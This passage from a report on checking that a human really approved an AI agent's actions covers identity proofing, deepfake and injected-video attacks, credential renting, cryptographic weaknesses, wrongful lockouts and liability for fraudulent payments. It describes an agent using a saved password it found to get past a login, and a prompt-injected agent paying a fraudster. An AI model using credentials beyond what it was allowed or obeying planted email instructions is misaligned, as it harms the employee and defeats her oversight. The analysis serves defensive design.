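The best evidence for a second approver comes from bank branches. Under the UK's Banking Protocol, trained staff look for signs that a customer is being defrauded and call the police. In one case, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work tried to withdraw another £15,000 while two roofers waited outside in a van. An employee raised the alarm, and police arrested the roofers. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025. That is the industry's own estimate and has no comparison group, but the scheme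 shows that an outsider can sometimes spot fraud that the payer misses.

A colleague who receives the same prompt on a phone is a weaker safeguard. If two people each miss 55% of harmful requests independently, both will miss the same request about 30% of the time. If both rely on the same misleading description, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and that rate could stay close to 55%. Each may also read less carefully because they expect the other to check.

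The second approver should therefore have a separate source of information. Someone in human resources could call the employee on the phone number already in her file and ask her to read out the new account number from her bank's app. If the agent had entered a fraudster's account number, the two account numbers wouldn't match, even if she had approved the original request without reading it.

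## Can the check be passed without the right person?

A thief who can pass the check himself doesn't need to deceive the employee. He might enrol under her name before she does, defeat her account's face check, or convince a help desk that he is the employee and has lost his phone. He might also pay a stranger for the use of a genuine credential. Separately, the agent may already hold enough of her secrets to pass the check in her place.

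### Forged documents and synthetic faces

At IAL2, the middle of NIST's three identity levels, an employee can enrol from home by photographing her driver's licence and taking a selfie. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* set maximum error rates for the software that checks them. Automated document checks may accept at most 10% of forgeries. Face comparison may match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons. A provider that collects faces remotely must also use liveness detection, which looks for signs that a living person, not a photograph or mask, is in front of the camera. In tests, it must accept fewer than 7% of these fakes.

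A fraudster can choose which of the two checks to attack. If he forges a licence with the employee's details and his own photograph, his real face will match it, and he has to beat only the document check. If he has stolen her genuine licence, he has to beat only the liveness check. His success rate could therefore be as high as 10%, the weaker of the two limits, rather than the 0.7% obtained by multiplying 10% by 7%.

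A provider can guard against forged photographs by comparing the applicant's face with the portrait in the issuer's records. It can also read the signed data in a passport's chip, which a forger can't rewrite without the issuing country's private key. The 10% allowance applies only to software that inspects pictures of documents.

NIST also requires providers to confirm that the applicant isn't recorded as dead, and recommends that they look for phone numbers recently moved to a new device and for devices used in many applications. These checks work best against a fraudster who applies in bulk, and less well against a thief who applies once to steal one employee's salary. Providers must also guard against collusion by their own staff, since a bribed employee could approve a forgery that the software would have rejected.

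### Injected video

The 7% limit applies only to fakes held up to a camera. In an injection attack, the fraudster inserts false video between the camera and the provider's server. NIST warns that attackers increasingly combine injection with AI-generated faces and documents, and that every type of remote identity proofing is vulnerable to some degree. Comparing faces doesn't prevent the attack, because a good deepfake of the employee will match the portrait on her licence. Liveness detection makes the attack harder, but NIST considers it insufficient on its own.

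Providers must therefore look for signs of a virtual camera or an emulated phone, and check what they receive for manipulation. In live video sessions, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move. NIST sets no maximum success rate for injected video, but it requires providers to test their image analysis against known fakes and tell relying parties, on request, how many it missed. An employer should ask for that figure, because a product could meet the 7% limit and still do badly against injected video.

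Independent tests give some reason for caution about liveness checks. In 2023, NIST evaluated 82 liveness programs from 45 developers against nine kinds of attack. Some caught two or three kinds, but none caught them all. The tests didn't cover injected video, and video generators have improved greatly since. Deepfakes can also fool people. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were deepfakes.

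Injection is much harder when the provider owns the camera. At IAL3, the applicant goes to a site the provider controls, so a fraudster would have to tamper with the provider's equipment or appear in a convincing disguise.

### Ten tries at a face check

NIST is more cautious about biometrics at login than at enrolment. A service may accept a face or fingerprint only together with a physical authenticator, such as the phone that holds the employee's passkey. It must not use voice comparison at all, so a payroll system could not recognise employees by voice over the phone, however accurate its software was.

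Face and fingerprint systems must keep false matches to at most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group. The 7% limit on successful attacks is required for remote enrolment but only recommended for login. A system may allow five failures in a row, or ten if its attack detection meets NIST's standards. After that, it must impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each new try. It must switch biometrics off after 50 failures in total, or 100 with attack detection.

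Suppose a thief has a fake of the employee's face that passes the check 7% of the time, and he tries ten times. If the tries are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.93¹⁰, or about 0.48, so he has about a 52% chance of getting in.

| Tries | A stranger's own face, at 1 in 10,000 | A fake of the employee's face, at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 52% |
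| 100 | 1% | 99.9% |

The enforced waits would add only 45 minutes to the last 90 tries. On these assumptions, the permitted number of failures is far too high, but NIST lets organisations set lower limits. With three tries, the thief's chance would be about 20%.

The 7% figure is an upper limit, and a good product may accept far fewer fakes. At 1% per try, a thief would have less than a 10% chance of getting through in ten tries. The tries also aren't independent, because a system that detects a mask once will probably detect it again. In the extreme case, 7% of masks always work and the rest never do, so a thief with one mask has a 7% chance however often he tries. A thief who used each failure to improve the fake could do better than the table suggests.

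The attacker also needs the employee's phone. If 1 employee in 1,000 loses her phone to someone able to make such a fake, the 52% becomes about 0.05% across the workforce. This is the main reason a fairly weak face check can still be useful. The check protects a stolen phone for a while, and requiring the phone stops people who have only the employee's photograph. The protection is weaker against a relative who can pick up the phone at night, or a thief who has watched her type the PIN that works in place of her face.

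NIST recommends comparing faces and fingerprints on the person's own device, because a central service can be attacked on a larger scale. A thief who beats the check on one phone gains one account, but a flaw in a central face-matching service could expose every employee who uses it.

### When the agent answers the check

An agent can sometimes pass a check by using its user's real credentials. Fisher and Galluzzo's post for NIST describes agents that people install on their own computers and run under their own user accounts. Such an agent can impersonate its user and reach whatever the user can reach, which often includes keys and tokens that other programs have left in plain files. The post warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials while looking for a way to reach its goal. This can happen without an attack. For example, an agent told to get the salary moved by Friday might meet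 a login prompt, find a saved password in the employee's notes, and use it to log in.

Agents can also ask users for their passwords. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools, has a feature for requesting more information from the user partway through a task. The protocol's documentation warns against using this feature for sensitive information, but an employee who wants the job finished may type in her password anyway.

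Two-factor login prevents an agent from passing the check alone only if at least one factor is inaccessible to the agent. The employee's password may be in the chat window, and her text messages may sync to the laptop where the agent works. The agent could then supply both factors, and the payroll system would still record a two-factor login.

An agent can use a key held in protected hardware to sign things but can't copy the key. The agent's access therefore ends when the employee removes it from the laptop, whereas a copied key would keep working. To stop the agent from using the key before then, the chip must sign only after a step the agent can't complete, such as a fingerprint check. NIST requires the biometric step to be separate from unlocking the device, even if both use the same finger, though it lets agencies relax this for phones they manage. Under the default rule, an employee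 who unlocked her phone at 9:00 would have to touch the sensor again to approve a change at 9:05.

A PIN is weaker, because an agent that controls the computer could record it and enter it later. Breckenridge and colleagues' argument for a separate device therefore applies to PINs and passwords as much as to a tap on "approve". A separate phone with a hardware-held key and a fresh fingerprint is about the least that a payroll system should accept as evidence that a human acted. This setup requires someone other than the agent to be present, though that person may still approve the wrong thing.

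### Account recovery

People lose phones and forget PINs, so every service needs a way to let them back in. Suppose an impostor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the payroll system's login and a 1 in 100 chance of talking his way through account recovery. If he tries both, his chance of getting in is about 1.01%. Making the login ten times stronger would only reduce that to 1.001%, which is too small an improvement to justify the expense.

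Account recovery can reopen gaps that the login rules close. NIST's ban on emailed login codes doesn't cover recovery codes, so an agent with access to the employee's mailbox could still read one. Some services also issue saved codes for emergencies, and an agent with access to her laptop could read those if she keeps them in a file there.

Limits on failed logins can also help a thief. After too many failures, the service disables the authenticator and the owner must register it again. A thief who can't pass the check could use up the tries on purpose, then write to human resources as a frustrated, locked-out employee, much as the thieves in Canada posed as their victims.

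The most reliable remedy is to treat recovery as a new enrolment. The provider could repeat the identity proofing or, at IAL3, compare the person with the biometric it kept. NIST requires providers to document when they verify someone again, and gives account recovery as an example, so an employer can read the policy before choosing a provider. If the proofing is repeated remotely, though, it has the usual weaknesses of remote proofing. An easier precaution is to block bank account changes for ten days after any recovery and tell the employee through her other contact details.

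Anonymity generally makes recovery harder, but an issuer that enrols people by iris scan can recognise a returning person by scanning them again. A new scan should be harder to fake than a story told to a help desk. If the issuer relies on a secret recovery code instead, anyone who has the code can use it.

### Credentials that people share, rent or sell

Every check discussed so far assumes that the rightful holder wants to keep impostors out. If she lends someone her phone and shares her PIN, the borrower's login is technically valid. Because families often share a phone, NIST advises public services against blocking a device merely because several people have registered it, though they may cap how many people can register the same device.

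Biometrics can't rule out collusion or coercion. A person who has agreed to take part in a fraud, or who is acting under threat, can present her own face whenever the fraudster needs it. She would pass both liveness detection and face comparison, because she is a living person and the face is hers.

Whether the wrong person can pass an anonymous personhood check depends largely on the price of renting someone else's credential and how much the renter stands to gain. Suppose people will rent out their credentials for $30. Nobody would pay that for 100 free searches worth a dollar or two, so a limit of one account per person would protect the search company. But a thief with 1,000 stolen payroll logins would pay $30,000 for 1,000 credentials and stand to take $4.2 million, a month's pay from each login. Renting would remain profitable until the price approached $4,200 per credential.

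Designers can raise the price of renting a verified identity by making it more work for the owner. If the key can't leave the owner's phone, she has to hand over the phone or stay available to unlock it. If each use requires a fresh face check, she has to appear every time. AgentKit imposes neither requirement for routine requests, so she could register a renter's wallet in a minute and do nothing more. She would mainly lose her own share of the free requests, which wouldn't matter if she never used them.

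Named approval discourages people from renting out their credentials more than anonymous approval does, because investigators will find the seller's name on the record. Lending a credential is even riskier if it also controls the seller's salary or bank account. Neither risk does much to deter someone who is desperate or who lives where the victim's police can't easily reach them. People lend their bank accounts to money launderers despite both risks.

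### What AI was supposed to be unable to do

In 2024, AI couldn't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, and Adler and colleagues based personhood credentials on these two limits.

The offline limit still looks sound, because no AI system can walk into a passport office or sit in front of an iris scanner and pass for a human. But an AI system, or the criminal using it, can pay a person to enrol. The limit also protects only issuers that enrol people offline. An issuer that accepts a passport through a phone app relies on someone having once applied for that passport in person. To confirm that the same person is now holding the phone, it uses a remote face check, which is vulnerable to injected video.

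Breaking the cryptography is a harder way to pass the check. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to use less computation to forge signatures and factor keys in 1024-bit RSA, an old version of a widely used signature and encryption method. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. The findings do not break current algorithms. NIST requires the keys behind phishing-resistant logins to have at least 112 bits of security, meaning an attack would take about 2¹¹² steps. Cryptographers already rated 1024-bit RSA at about 80 bits, which takes roughly four billion times less work to attack, so a system that followed the guidelines wasn't using it.

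A more serious disclosure followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name any algorithm, but it describes the weaknesses as mathematical and says they are not an immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency and two other government bodies had said much the same, ruling out "an immediate and widespread threat".

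Other reports from that week can seem to contradict this. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) covers separate papers by Anthropic on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's newest standards. One paper describes a quantum attack that would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they spoke two days before the companies' statement.

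The best public guess about what is affected is that the common 256-bit elliptic curves, which allow short, fast signatures, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, infers this in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* because the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes these curves but leaves out RSA. Neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed it.

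If he is right, the problem extends well beyond personhood credentials, because most passkeys sign with one of those curves, P-256. A thief who could compute a private key from a public one would need only the payroll system's file of public keys to sign as any employee, without the employee's phone, PIN or face. Keeping the private key in hardware wouldn't help, because the thief wouldn't need to extract it. Cryptocurrency wallets, including the kind that AgentKit registers, generally use a 256-bit curve too.

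Anonymous approvers have more to lose than named ones, whose identities are already in services' records. The NSA list that Valsorda analyses also includes pairing-based cryptography, on which many compact zero-knowledge proofs depend. In a scheme like the earlier example, where a public entry of 13 hides a secret of 7, anyone able to work back from entries to secrets could forge approvals. They could also compute each member's pseudonym at every service and match it with old records, exposing visits from years before.

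The remedy is to change algorithms. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and urges organisations to move to them faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only when a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key, so the payroll system would have to stop accepting the old passkeys as well as adding new ones. Anonymous credentials will probably take longer, because NIST's new standards cover ordinary signatures and key exchange but not the zero-knowledge proofs that hide who is signing. Some proof systems already rely only on hashes, and designers could start with those.

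Adler and colleagues' assumption about cryptography is therefore no longer safe in general, though it may still hold for particular algorithms. An issuer should be able to replace its algorithm without finding and enrolling everyone again.

### How the three kinds of approval hold up

| Attack | Named approval | Anonymous approval | Advance approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged document or synthetic face at enrolment | Weakest with remote checks alone; a signed chip stops forged documents, and an attended session stops most injected video | Strong if people enrol in person; otherwise similar to a remote named check | Only as strong as the check before signing, and one success lasts until the mandate expires |
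| Fake face at a later login | The thief also needs the phone | The thief also needs the phone, unless a copied wallet key is enough | The thief needs to pass only once, to sign a new mandate |
| Agent that holds the password or controls the device | Fails unless approval needs a separate device | Fails in the same way; an AgentKit agent can prove human backing alone by design | Limits hold if the service enforces them and the agent can't sign a new mandate |
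| Account recovery by an impostor | The provider can repeat the identity proofing | A new iris scan can work well; a recovery code works for anyone who has it | An impostor who recovers the account can sign a wider mandate |
| Willing sharing, renting or sale | The name on record deters some people | Cheap to rent unless the owner must be present each time | The owner can lend an agent's authority, but the limits cap what a borrower can do |
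| A broken signature algorithm | Forged approvals | Forged approvals and, in some designs, the loss of past anonymity | Forged mandates with any limits the thief likes |

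## Who is locked out, and what the checks cost in time

Stricter checks keep out more impostors, but they can also turn away people who are who they claim to be. An employee who fails identity proofing can't switch her salary to a new bank account. If she has already closed the old one, her employer can't deposit her $4,200 on payday.

People mostly go through identity proofing once, but they spend time on approval whenever an agent requests it. Suppose proofing takes the employee 20 minutes. She then approves two requests each working day, spending 33 seconds on each, as Hossain's volunteers did when they saw a summary of the consequences. Over 240 working days, the approvals take about 4.4 hours. Approval is therefore the larger burden for someone who passes proofing, and a mandate would remove much of it. But a mandate doesn't help someone who can't pass the identity check that comes before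 signing it.

### What counts as passing

Published pass rates are hard to compare. The US General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, a shared login service for government websites. When a reporter asked for Login.gov's pass rate, GSA replied that definitions vary across agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA issues a ‘roadmap’ for Login.gov’s future* (2023).

The way a pass rate is defined can change the result a great deal. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays a private company, ID.me, to check taxpayers at IAL2. ID.me reports a "true pass rate" that leaves out people who abandon the process and people it considers probable fraudsters, according to *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. If 1,000 people started, and 600 passed, 150 failed, 200 gave up and 50 looked like fraudsters, the true pass rate would be 600 ÷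 750, or 80%. The overall pass rate that NIST recommends counts everyone who starts, so it would be 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%.

In 2022, the head of the IRS told Congress that about 70% of people got through ID.me's check, compared with about 40% under the previous system, which relied on what people knew. If both rates were measured the same way, the stronger check locked out a smaller share of people. ID.me records how long proofing takes, but GAO doesn't give the times, so the 20 minutes above is an assumption.

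The best figures on in-person proofing come from a Login.gov pilot in early 2024 that let people choose a post office from the start. GAO reported in October 2024 that 48,505 people passed during the pilot, 1,138 (2.3%) of them in person. More than half of those 1,138 had chosen the post office at the outset, so it wasn't only a fallback for people whose uploads had failed. On one day in May 2024, 124 people obtained a barcode to take to a post office and 114 people passed at one. These counts don't give a pass rate, because people have 30 days to use a barcode and many of the 114 had probably obtained theirs earlier.

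Some people fail while creating an account, before identity proofing begins. The Small Business Administration told GAO that 30% to 40% of its users failed at this step on Login.gov, and that the choice of login methods could confuse them. Cruz Cain (2026) told Congress in *Identity Verification* that, as of July 2026, GSA had still not agreed with other agencies on when it would fix the technical problems they had reported.

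### Five products and 3,991 people

GSA has also tested how often commercial products refuse genuine people. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 3,991 volunteers from across the United States. Each volunteer used their own phone to photograph an identity card and take a selfie for each of five products, in random order. The researchers gave the products code names and reviewed the attempts to exclude fraud, so nearly every refusal was a mistake.

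| Product | Genuine people refused | Range that chance could explain | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones, refused more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

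The researchers found each range by redrawing the sample at random 1,000 times and measuring how far any group's rate strayed by chance. Dingo rejected more than 21.3% of Black volunteers, too far above its average for chance to be a likely explanation.

A product with a result of "None" may still have treated some groups differently, because the ranges that count as equitable are wide. This is partly because only 576 volunteers had the darkest skin tones. Marmot could have refused 14% of one group, a third more than its average, and still have counted as equitable. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all came close to their upper limits for people with the darkest skin. NIST sets a tighter limit for the biometric part of a check. The error rate for any sex, age group or skin tone may be at most 25% higher than the overall rate.

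The study may underestimate how many people end up locked out, because it leaves out volunteers who gave up partway, and they may have found the technology hardest. It could also overestimate the number, because volunteers never learned whether they had passed, whereas a real applicant who fails can try again with a better photo. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported that the results were preliminary. In Biometric Update's *GSA biometrics evaluation raises scope and purpose questions ahead of pilot*, an executive at FaceTec, which makes face-recognition software, objected that GSA had tested companies that often buy their face matching from others. That matters little to an employer, which buys the whole product.

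Fatima and colleagues had not yet worked out which step caused the refusals, but NIST's limits suggest that document checks may cause more of them than face comparison. NIST allows software that inspects pictures of documents to reject up to 10% of genuine ones, and face comparison to reject up to 1% of genuine matches. If the errors are independent, a provider could refuse 1 − 0.90 × 0.99, or about 11%, of genuine applicants at these two steps and still comply. Almost all of those refusals would come from the document check, so letting people try a different document could help more than buying better face recognition.

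### People without the documents or the phone

More than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank estimates summarised by eTrade for all, a development partnership. The number was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. Many of those without proof are children whose births were never registered (Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*), so the figure overstates how many workers couldn't prove their identity to a payroll system.

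In low- and middle-income countries, 95% of adults have an identity document, but in eight African countries, including Tanzania and Uganda, fewer than 70% do. Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011 World Bank says* reported that the most common obstacles are the cost of getting one and the travel required. For remote transactions, 2.9 billion people have no digital identity they can use. Women, rural communities and less educated people are the most affected, according to *Global Progress in Identification*, a summary from ESCAP, a UN commission for Asia and the Pacific.

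The IRS's online check requires an email address and a computer or phone with a camera, as well as a valid government photo ID. Only about half of Americans hold a valid passport, according to GSA. Someone without a fixed address can't rely on a code sent by post, and someone who shares an old phone may have trouble with both the selfie and the passkey. The same person often has several of these problems, since someone who has lost their home may have lost their documents and phone too.

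Anonymous proof of personhood can reach some people whom document checks exclude, because an iris scan doesn't require a passport. But a scan can wrongly match a newcomer to someone who has already enrolled. NIST lets the providers it covers make this mistake in at most one of every 1,000 searches, and requires a person to review the match before they refuse anyone because of it. World and other personhood issuers don't have to follow NIST's rule, and an issuer that keeps no names has less information for checking a match.

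### When the agent is how someone gets access

Disabled people can fail a check even when its face recognition works properly. A blind employee may struggle to centre her licence in the camera frame, and one with a tremor may not be able to hold the phone still. In comments that GAO published, the Department of Veterans Affairs complained that Login.gov, as of June 2024, did not fully comply with the US accessibility law for government technology.

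For some people, an agent may be the easiest way to use a payroll website. Suppose the employee can't use her hands and directs her agent by voice. The usual advice is to approve sensitive actions on a separate phone that the agent can't operate, but she needs software to operate that phone too. If the approval app accepts taps from her assistive software, an attacker who takes over the software can also approve actions, but blocking the software would leave her unable to use the app.

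An employer could offer the employee a device that reads the request aloud and has a physical switch she can press, or have someone in human resources confirm the new account number with her by phone. A call takes staff time and is easier to fake than a signature from a phone, but it lets her make the decision herself. She would lose that if the employer asked a relative to approve for her, though this would be less trouble for the employer.

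### Carers and people with power of attorney

A strict same-person check also rejects people who have the right to act for someone else. If the employee has a stroke and her brother holds her power of attorney, he may need to move her sick pay to an account he can use to pay her rent. He can't pass a check against her face, and she may be unable to pass it herself. Many families would get around this by using her phone and PIN, and the payroll log would then record every approval as hers.

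NIST deals with only part of this problem. It lets a provider accept an applicant reference, someone who knows the applicant and vouches for their identity or circumstances. The provider must first check the reference's own identity to at least the same level as the applicant's. If the provider and the relying party decide that they need proof of the relationship, a notarised power of attorney can provide it. This would let the brother help his sister enrol, but not approve anything afterwards. NIST also requires providers to have a policy on access to an account when its owner dies or becomes incapacitated, but leaves the content to them.

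A better arrangement would give the brother a login in his own name. The payroll system would check his identity and the power of attorney, record what he may change and until when, and send him the prompts. The log would then show who decided. ChainIT's protocol keeps similar records of authority for company employees. This arrangement wouldn't stop a dishonest brother with a genuine power of attorney, so the employer should also notify someone else, such as another relative, when he changes where the money goes.

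### 100,000 customers

The number of genuine people refused for each fraudster stopped depends heavily on how common fraud is. Suppose 100,000 customers apply to use a service. The check wrongly refuses 10% of genuine applicants, close to the best result in GSA's study, and stops 90% of fraudsters. These figures are illustrative. The 90% is especially uncertain, because GSA's published results don't cover fraud, and Cruz Cain told Congress that fraudulent accounts had passed Login.gov's IAL2 check.

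| Share of applicants who are fraudsters | Genuine people refused | Fraudsters stopped | Genuine people refused for each fraudster stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 90 | 111 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 900 | 11 |
| 5% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 2 |

Manual review can reduce the number of genuine people locked out. Suppose trained staff review everyone the software refused, at $40 per person, and accept 95% of the genuine people and 20% of the fraudsters. At a fraud rate of 1%, they would let in 9,405 genuine people and leave 495 locked out. They would also let in 180 fraudsters and keep out the other 720. If each of those 720 would have stolen one $4,200 salary, the service would prevent about $3 million in losses and spend $432,000 on reviews.

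At a fraud rate of 0.1%, the same process prevents losses of about $302,000 and spends $403,000 on reviews. An employer with so little fraud would do better checking only the people who ask to change a bank account, or using the delays and limits that critics of identity checks prefer. The comparison also leaves out the harm to people still locked out. That harm falls on them, so an employer that looks only at its own accounts will tend to choose too strict a check.

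### Remedies and what they give up

NIST expects organisations to weigh the harm to legitimate users when they tailor an assurance level, and it describes several ways to reduce that harm.

| Remedy | Whom it helps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A member of staff compares the faces | People whom the software wrongly rejects | Staff can mistake relatives and lookalikes for the applicant, and deepfakes can fool them over video |
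| A code sent by post | People without a camera or a good connection | Several days, and protection against relatives and people who redirect mail |
| A trusted referee | People with missing documents or records that don't match | Consistency, because the result depends on one person's judgement |
| An applicant reference | People whom somebody reliable can vouch for | Independent evidence, because two people could conspire |
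| A compensating control | People who can't meet one particular requirement | Whatever protection the replacement lacks |
| Redress | People who were wrongly refused or impersonated | Some security, because impostors can complain too |

A trusted referee is a trained official who can decide that someone has proved their identity even though the usual process failed. NIST's examples of people who may need one include disabled and older people, people experiencing homelessness, victims of identity theft and people displaced by disasters. If the employee's licence and tax record show different names because she recently married, the referee could accept a marriage certificate as evidence of the change. If no reliable records exist, the referee may compare her weaker documents with her strongest one. A forger with a consistent set of documents could pass that comparison, which is one reason NIST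 requires a record of every session with a referee, including the evidence presented and why the referee was involved.

Referees are for people who can't meet the ordinary requirements at IAL1 or IAL2, so an employer that insists on IAL3 can't use them to include those people. For adults, NIST recommends referees and references but doesn't require them, so an employer that wants referees should put them in its contract. NIST does require providers to offer redress that is easy to find and use, and to assess whether it works. Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (August 2026) lists alternative pathways for people who are hard to verify.

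Some remedies cost money but give up little security. NIST suggests bringing in-person proofing to people who lack fast internet, with appointments at a community centre, a post office or the applicant's home. An employer can similarly check everyone's identity when they are hired, which leaves time to resolve a failure before anyone urgently needs to change an account.

### When the approver is asleep

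An agent can work all night and may need approval while its approver is asleep. Suppose an employee sleeps eight hours a day and otherwise answers at once, and her agent's requests arrive at random times. A third of them arrive while she is asleep and wait four hours on average, so the average delay across all requests is 80 minutes. That average is misleading because most requests don't wait at all, while the rest wait until she wakes up. The wait could be longer if she is on a long flight or somewhere without a signal.

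The delay hardly matters for a salary change, which takes effect on the next payday. But it would make the agent miss concert tickets that sell out in ten minutes, so time-critical purchases are among the best uses for a mandate. For other tasks, the agent can ask in the evening for every approval it expects to need.

A company can appoint a second approver in another time zone, provided that person has authority over the action and enough information to judge it. A service must not treat silence as consent, because a thief would then send requests while the approver is asleep. If a request expires overnight after 15 minutes, the agent should have to ask again in the morning.

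Some actions are more dangerous to delay than to take. If the agent notices at night that someone has changed the employee's bank details, it should be able to freeze the change without waking her, because she can lift the freeze in the morning. The payroll system could allow this by requiring her approval only for sending money to a new account, not for blocking the payment.

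## Who is liable when a verified approval was wrong

If nobody freezes a fraudulent payment in time, someone has to bear the loss. Suppose the employee asks her agent to pay a builder's bill for $5,000. The agent searches her mailbox, follows hidden instructions in a fraudster's email, and sends the money to the fraudster's account. In one version, the agent acts only on a mandate she signed in advance, which allows payments of up to $6,000 for home repairs. In the other, her bank also shows her the amount and the account number on her phone, and she approves them with her passkey without noticing that the account isn't the builder's.

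Lawmakers wrote the relevant rules with human payers in mind. According to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants with disputed card payments, no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK is specific to purchases by agents. The table gives the likely outcome for her and for a European or British customer who loses a similar sum.

| How the money moved | Under the mandate alone | After a fresh approval |
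|---|---|---|
| US bank transfer | Unsettled; she may lose everything | She probably loses everything |
| US wire transfer | She loses everything if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | The same |
| US credit card | She can probably dispute the charge, because no repairs took place | The same |
| EU bank transfer | A quick refund if she didn't consent to this payment | Probably no refund under current law |
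| UK bank transfer | A refund if she didn't consent; otherwise unclear | A refund in most cases |

### Regulation E and the borrowed password

Regulation E covers most electronic transfers from US consumers' bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and she received no benefit. She would then lose at most $50 if she reported the problem within two business days, and up to $500 if she took longer. If the transfer was authorised, she would lose the full $5,000.

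The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of access to her account. An official comment gives the example of a family member or co-worker who has permission to make transfers but goes beyond it. The consumer is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that this person no longer has permission.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from a US law firm, applies the same reasoning to agents. Goodwin considers liability between a user and her bank largely settled, because users are generally liable for payments made with login details they gave away, whether to a person or to an AI. But the Consumer Bankers Association, whose members would benefit from that reading, writes in its white paper that it is uncertain how existing consumer protection rules apply to agents' payments.

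How Regulation E applies here seems uncertain, because it defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as the employee's tool, like a web browser, in which case she initiated the transfer herself. It could instead decide that she furnished access to the company that runs the agent. Either way, she would lose the money. She would get it back only if the court decided that the fraudster initiated the transfer by feeding instructions to her agent.

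CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* give her some support. Under them, a consumer whom a fraudster tricks into revealing a password does not count as having furnished it. A transfer is also unauthorised if a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and uses its mobile wallet, and hijacking her agent resembles that. The bank would reply that nobody broke into anything, because the agent read an email as she had asked and used access she had given it. The bank's case would be stronger if the agent had misread the builder's account number, since no fraudster would be involved.

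How she gave the agent access could also matter. An access device is something the consumer may use to initiate transfers. Her password clearly qualifies, but a token that only the agent can use may not. If the token doesn't qualify, the bank would have to show that the agent had actual authority for this payment. A mandate that listed the builder's account number would then protect her, because a payment to any other account would exceed it. Her broad mandate for home repairs makes it easier for the bank to argue that the agent had authority. These arguments are untested for agents, and Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on them when it checked in November 2026.

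She loses most of these arguments if she gave a fresh approval. She saw and confirmed the amount and account number, so the bank can say she initiated the transfer. Regulation E protects her when a fraudster tricks her into sharing a password and then moves the money himself, but not when he tricks her into moving it herself. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), which represents low-income consumers, wants Congress to close gaps in the underlying law that leave fraud victims unprotected.

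A diverted salary is different because the money never leaves the employee's account. She would have to argue that her employer still owes her the $4,200, and the employer would point to her approval of the new account.

### Wire transfers and credit cards

Goodwin explains that states apply Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code to wire transfers and business payments. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it. This is the clearest example for critics who say that verification shifts losses onto users. A bank that checks a passkey signature as agreed has done much of what it needs to avoid liability, even if the wrong person was holding the phone.

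The employee would be better off if she had paid by credit card. Implied or apparent authority is enough to make a credit card charge authorized, which is a looser test than Regulation E's, but she can also dispute a charge for goods or services she never received. The fraudster won't repair her house, so she has a good claim even if she approved the charge herself. Merchants usually pay for such refunds, but if the fraudster has disappeared, the firm that processed his card payments may have to pay instead.

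### Contracts made by software

Two other US laws deal with whether an agent can commit its user to a contract, and neither requires a human to approve the contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts between "electronic agents" even if no individual reviewed what the programs did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

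Identity checks can help a seller prove that an electronic signature was a particular person's act. The uniform act allows the seller to prove this in any manner, including by showing that its security procedure was effective. If the employee's agent ordered the wrong boiler, an honest seller could use a mandate signed with her passkey to hold her to the order.

The uniform act also lets an individual undo some errors she makes while dealing with another party's program, if the program had no way for her to prevent or correct them. This gives sellers a reason to add a confirmation step. But the provision concerns an individual's own error, such as typing 11 when she wanted 1, and may not cover an error by her agent. Neither law determines whether her bank must refund a fraudulent payment.

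### Refund first, argue later in the EU

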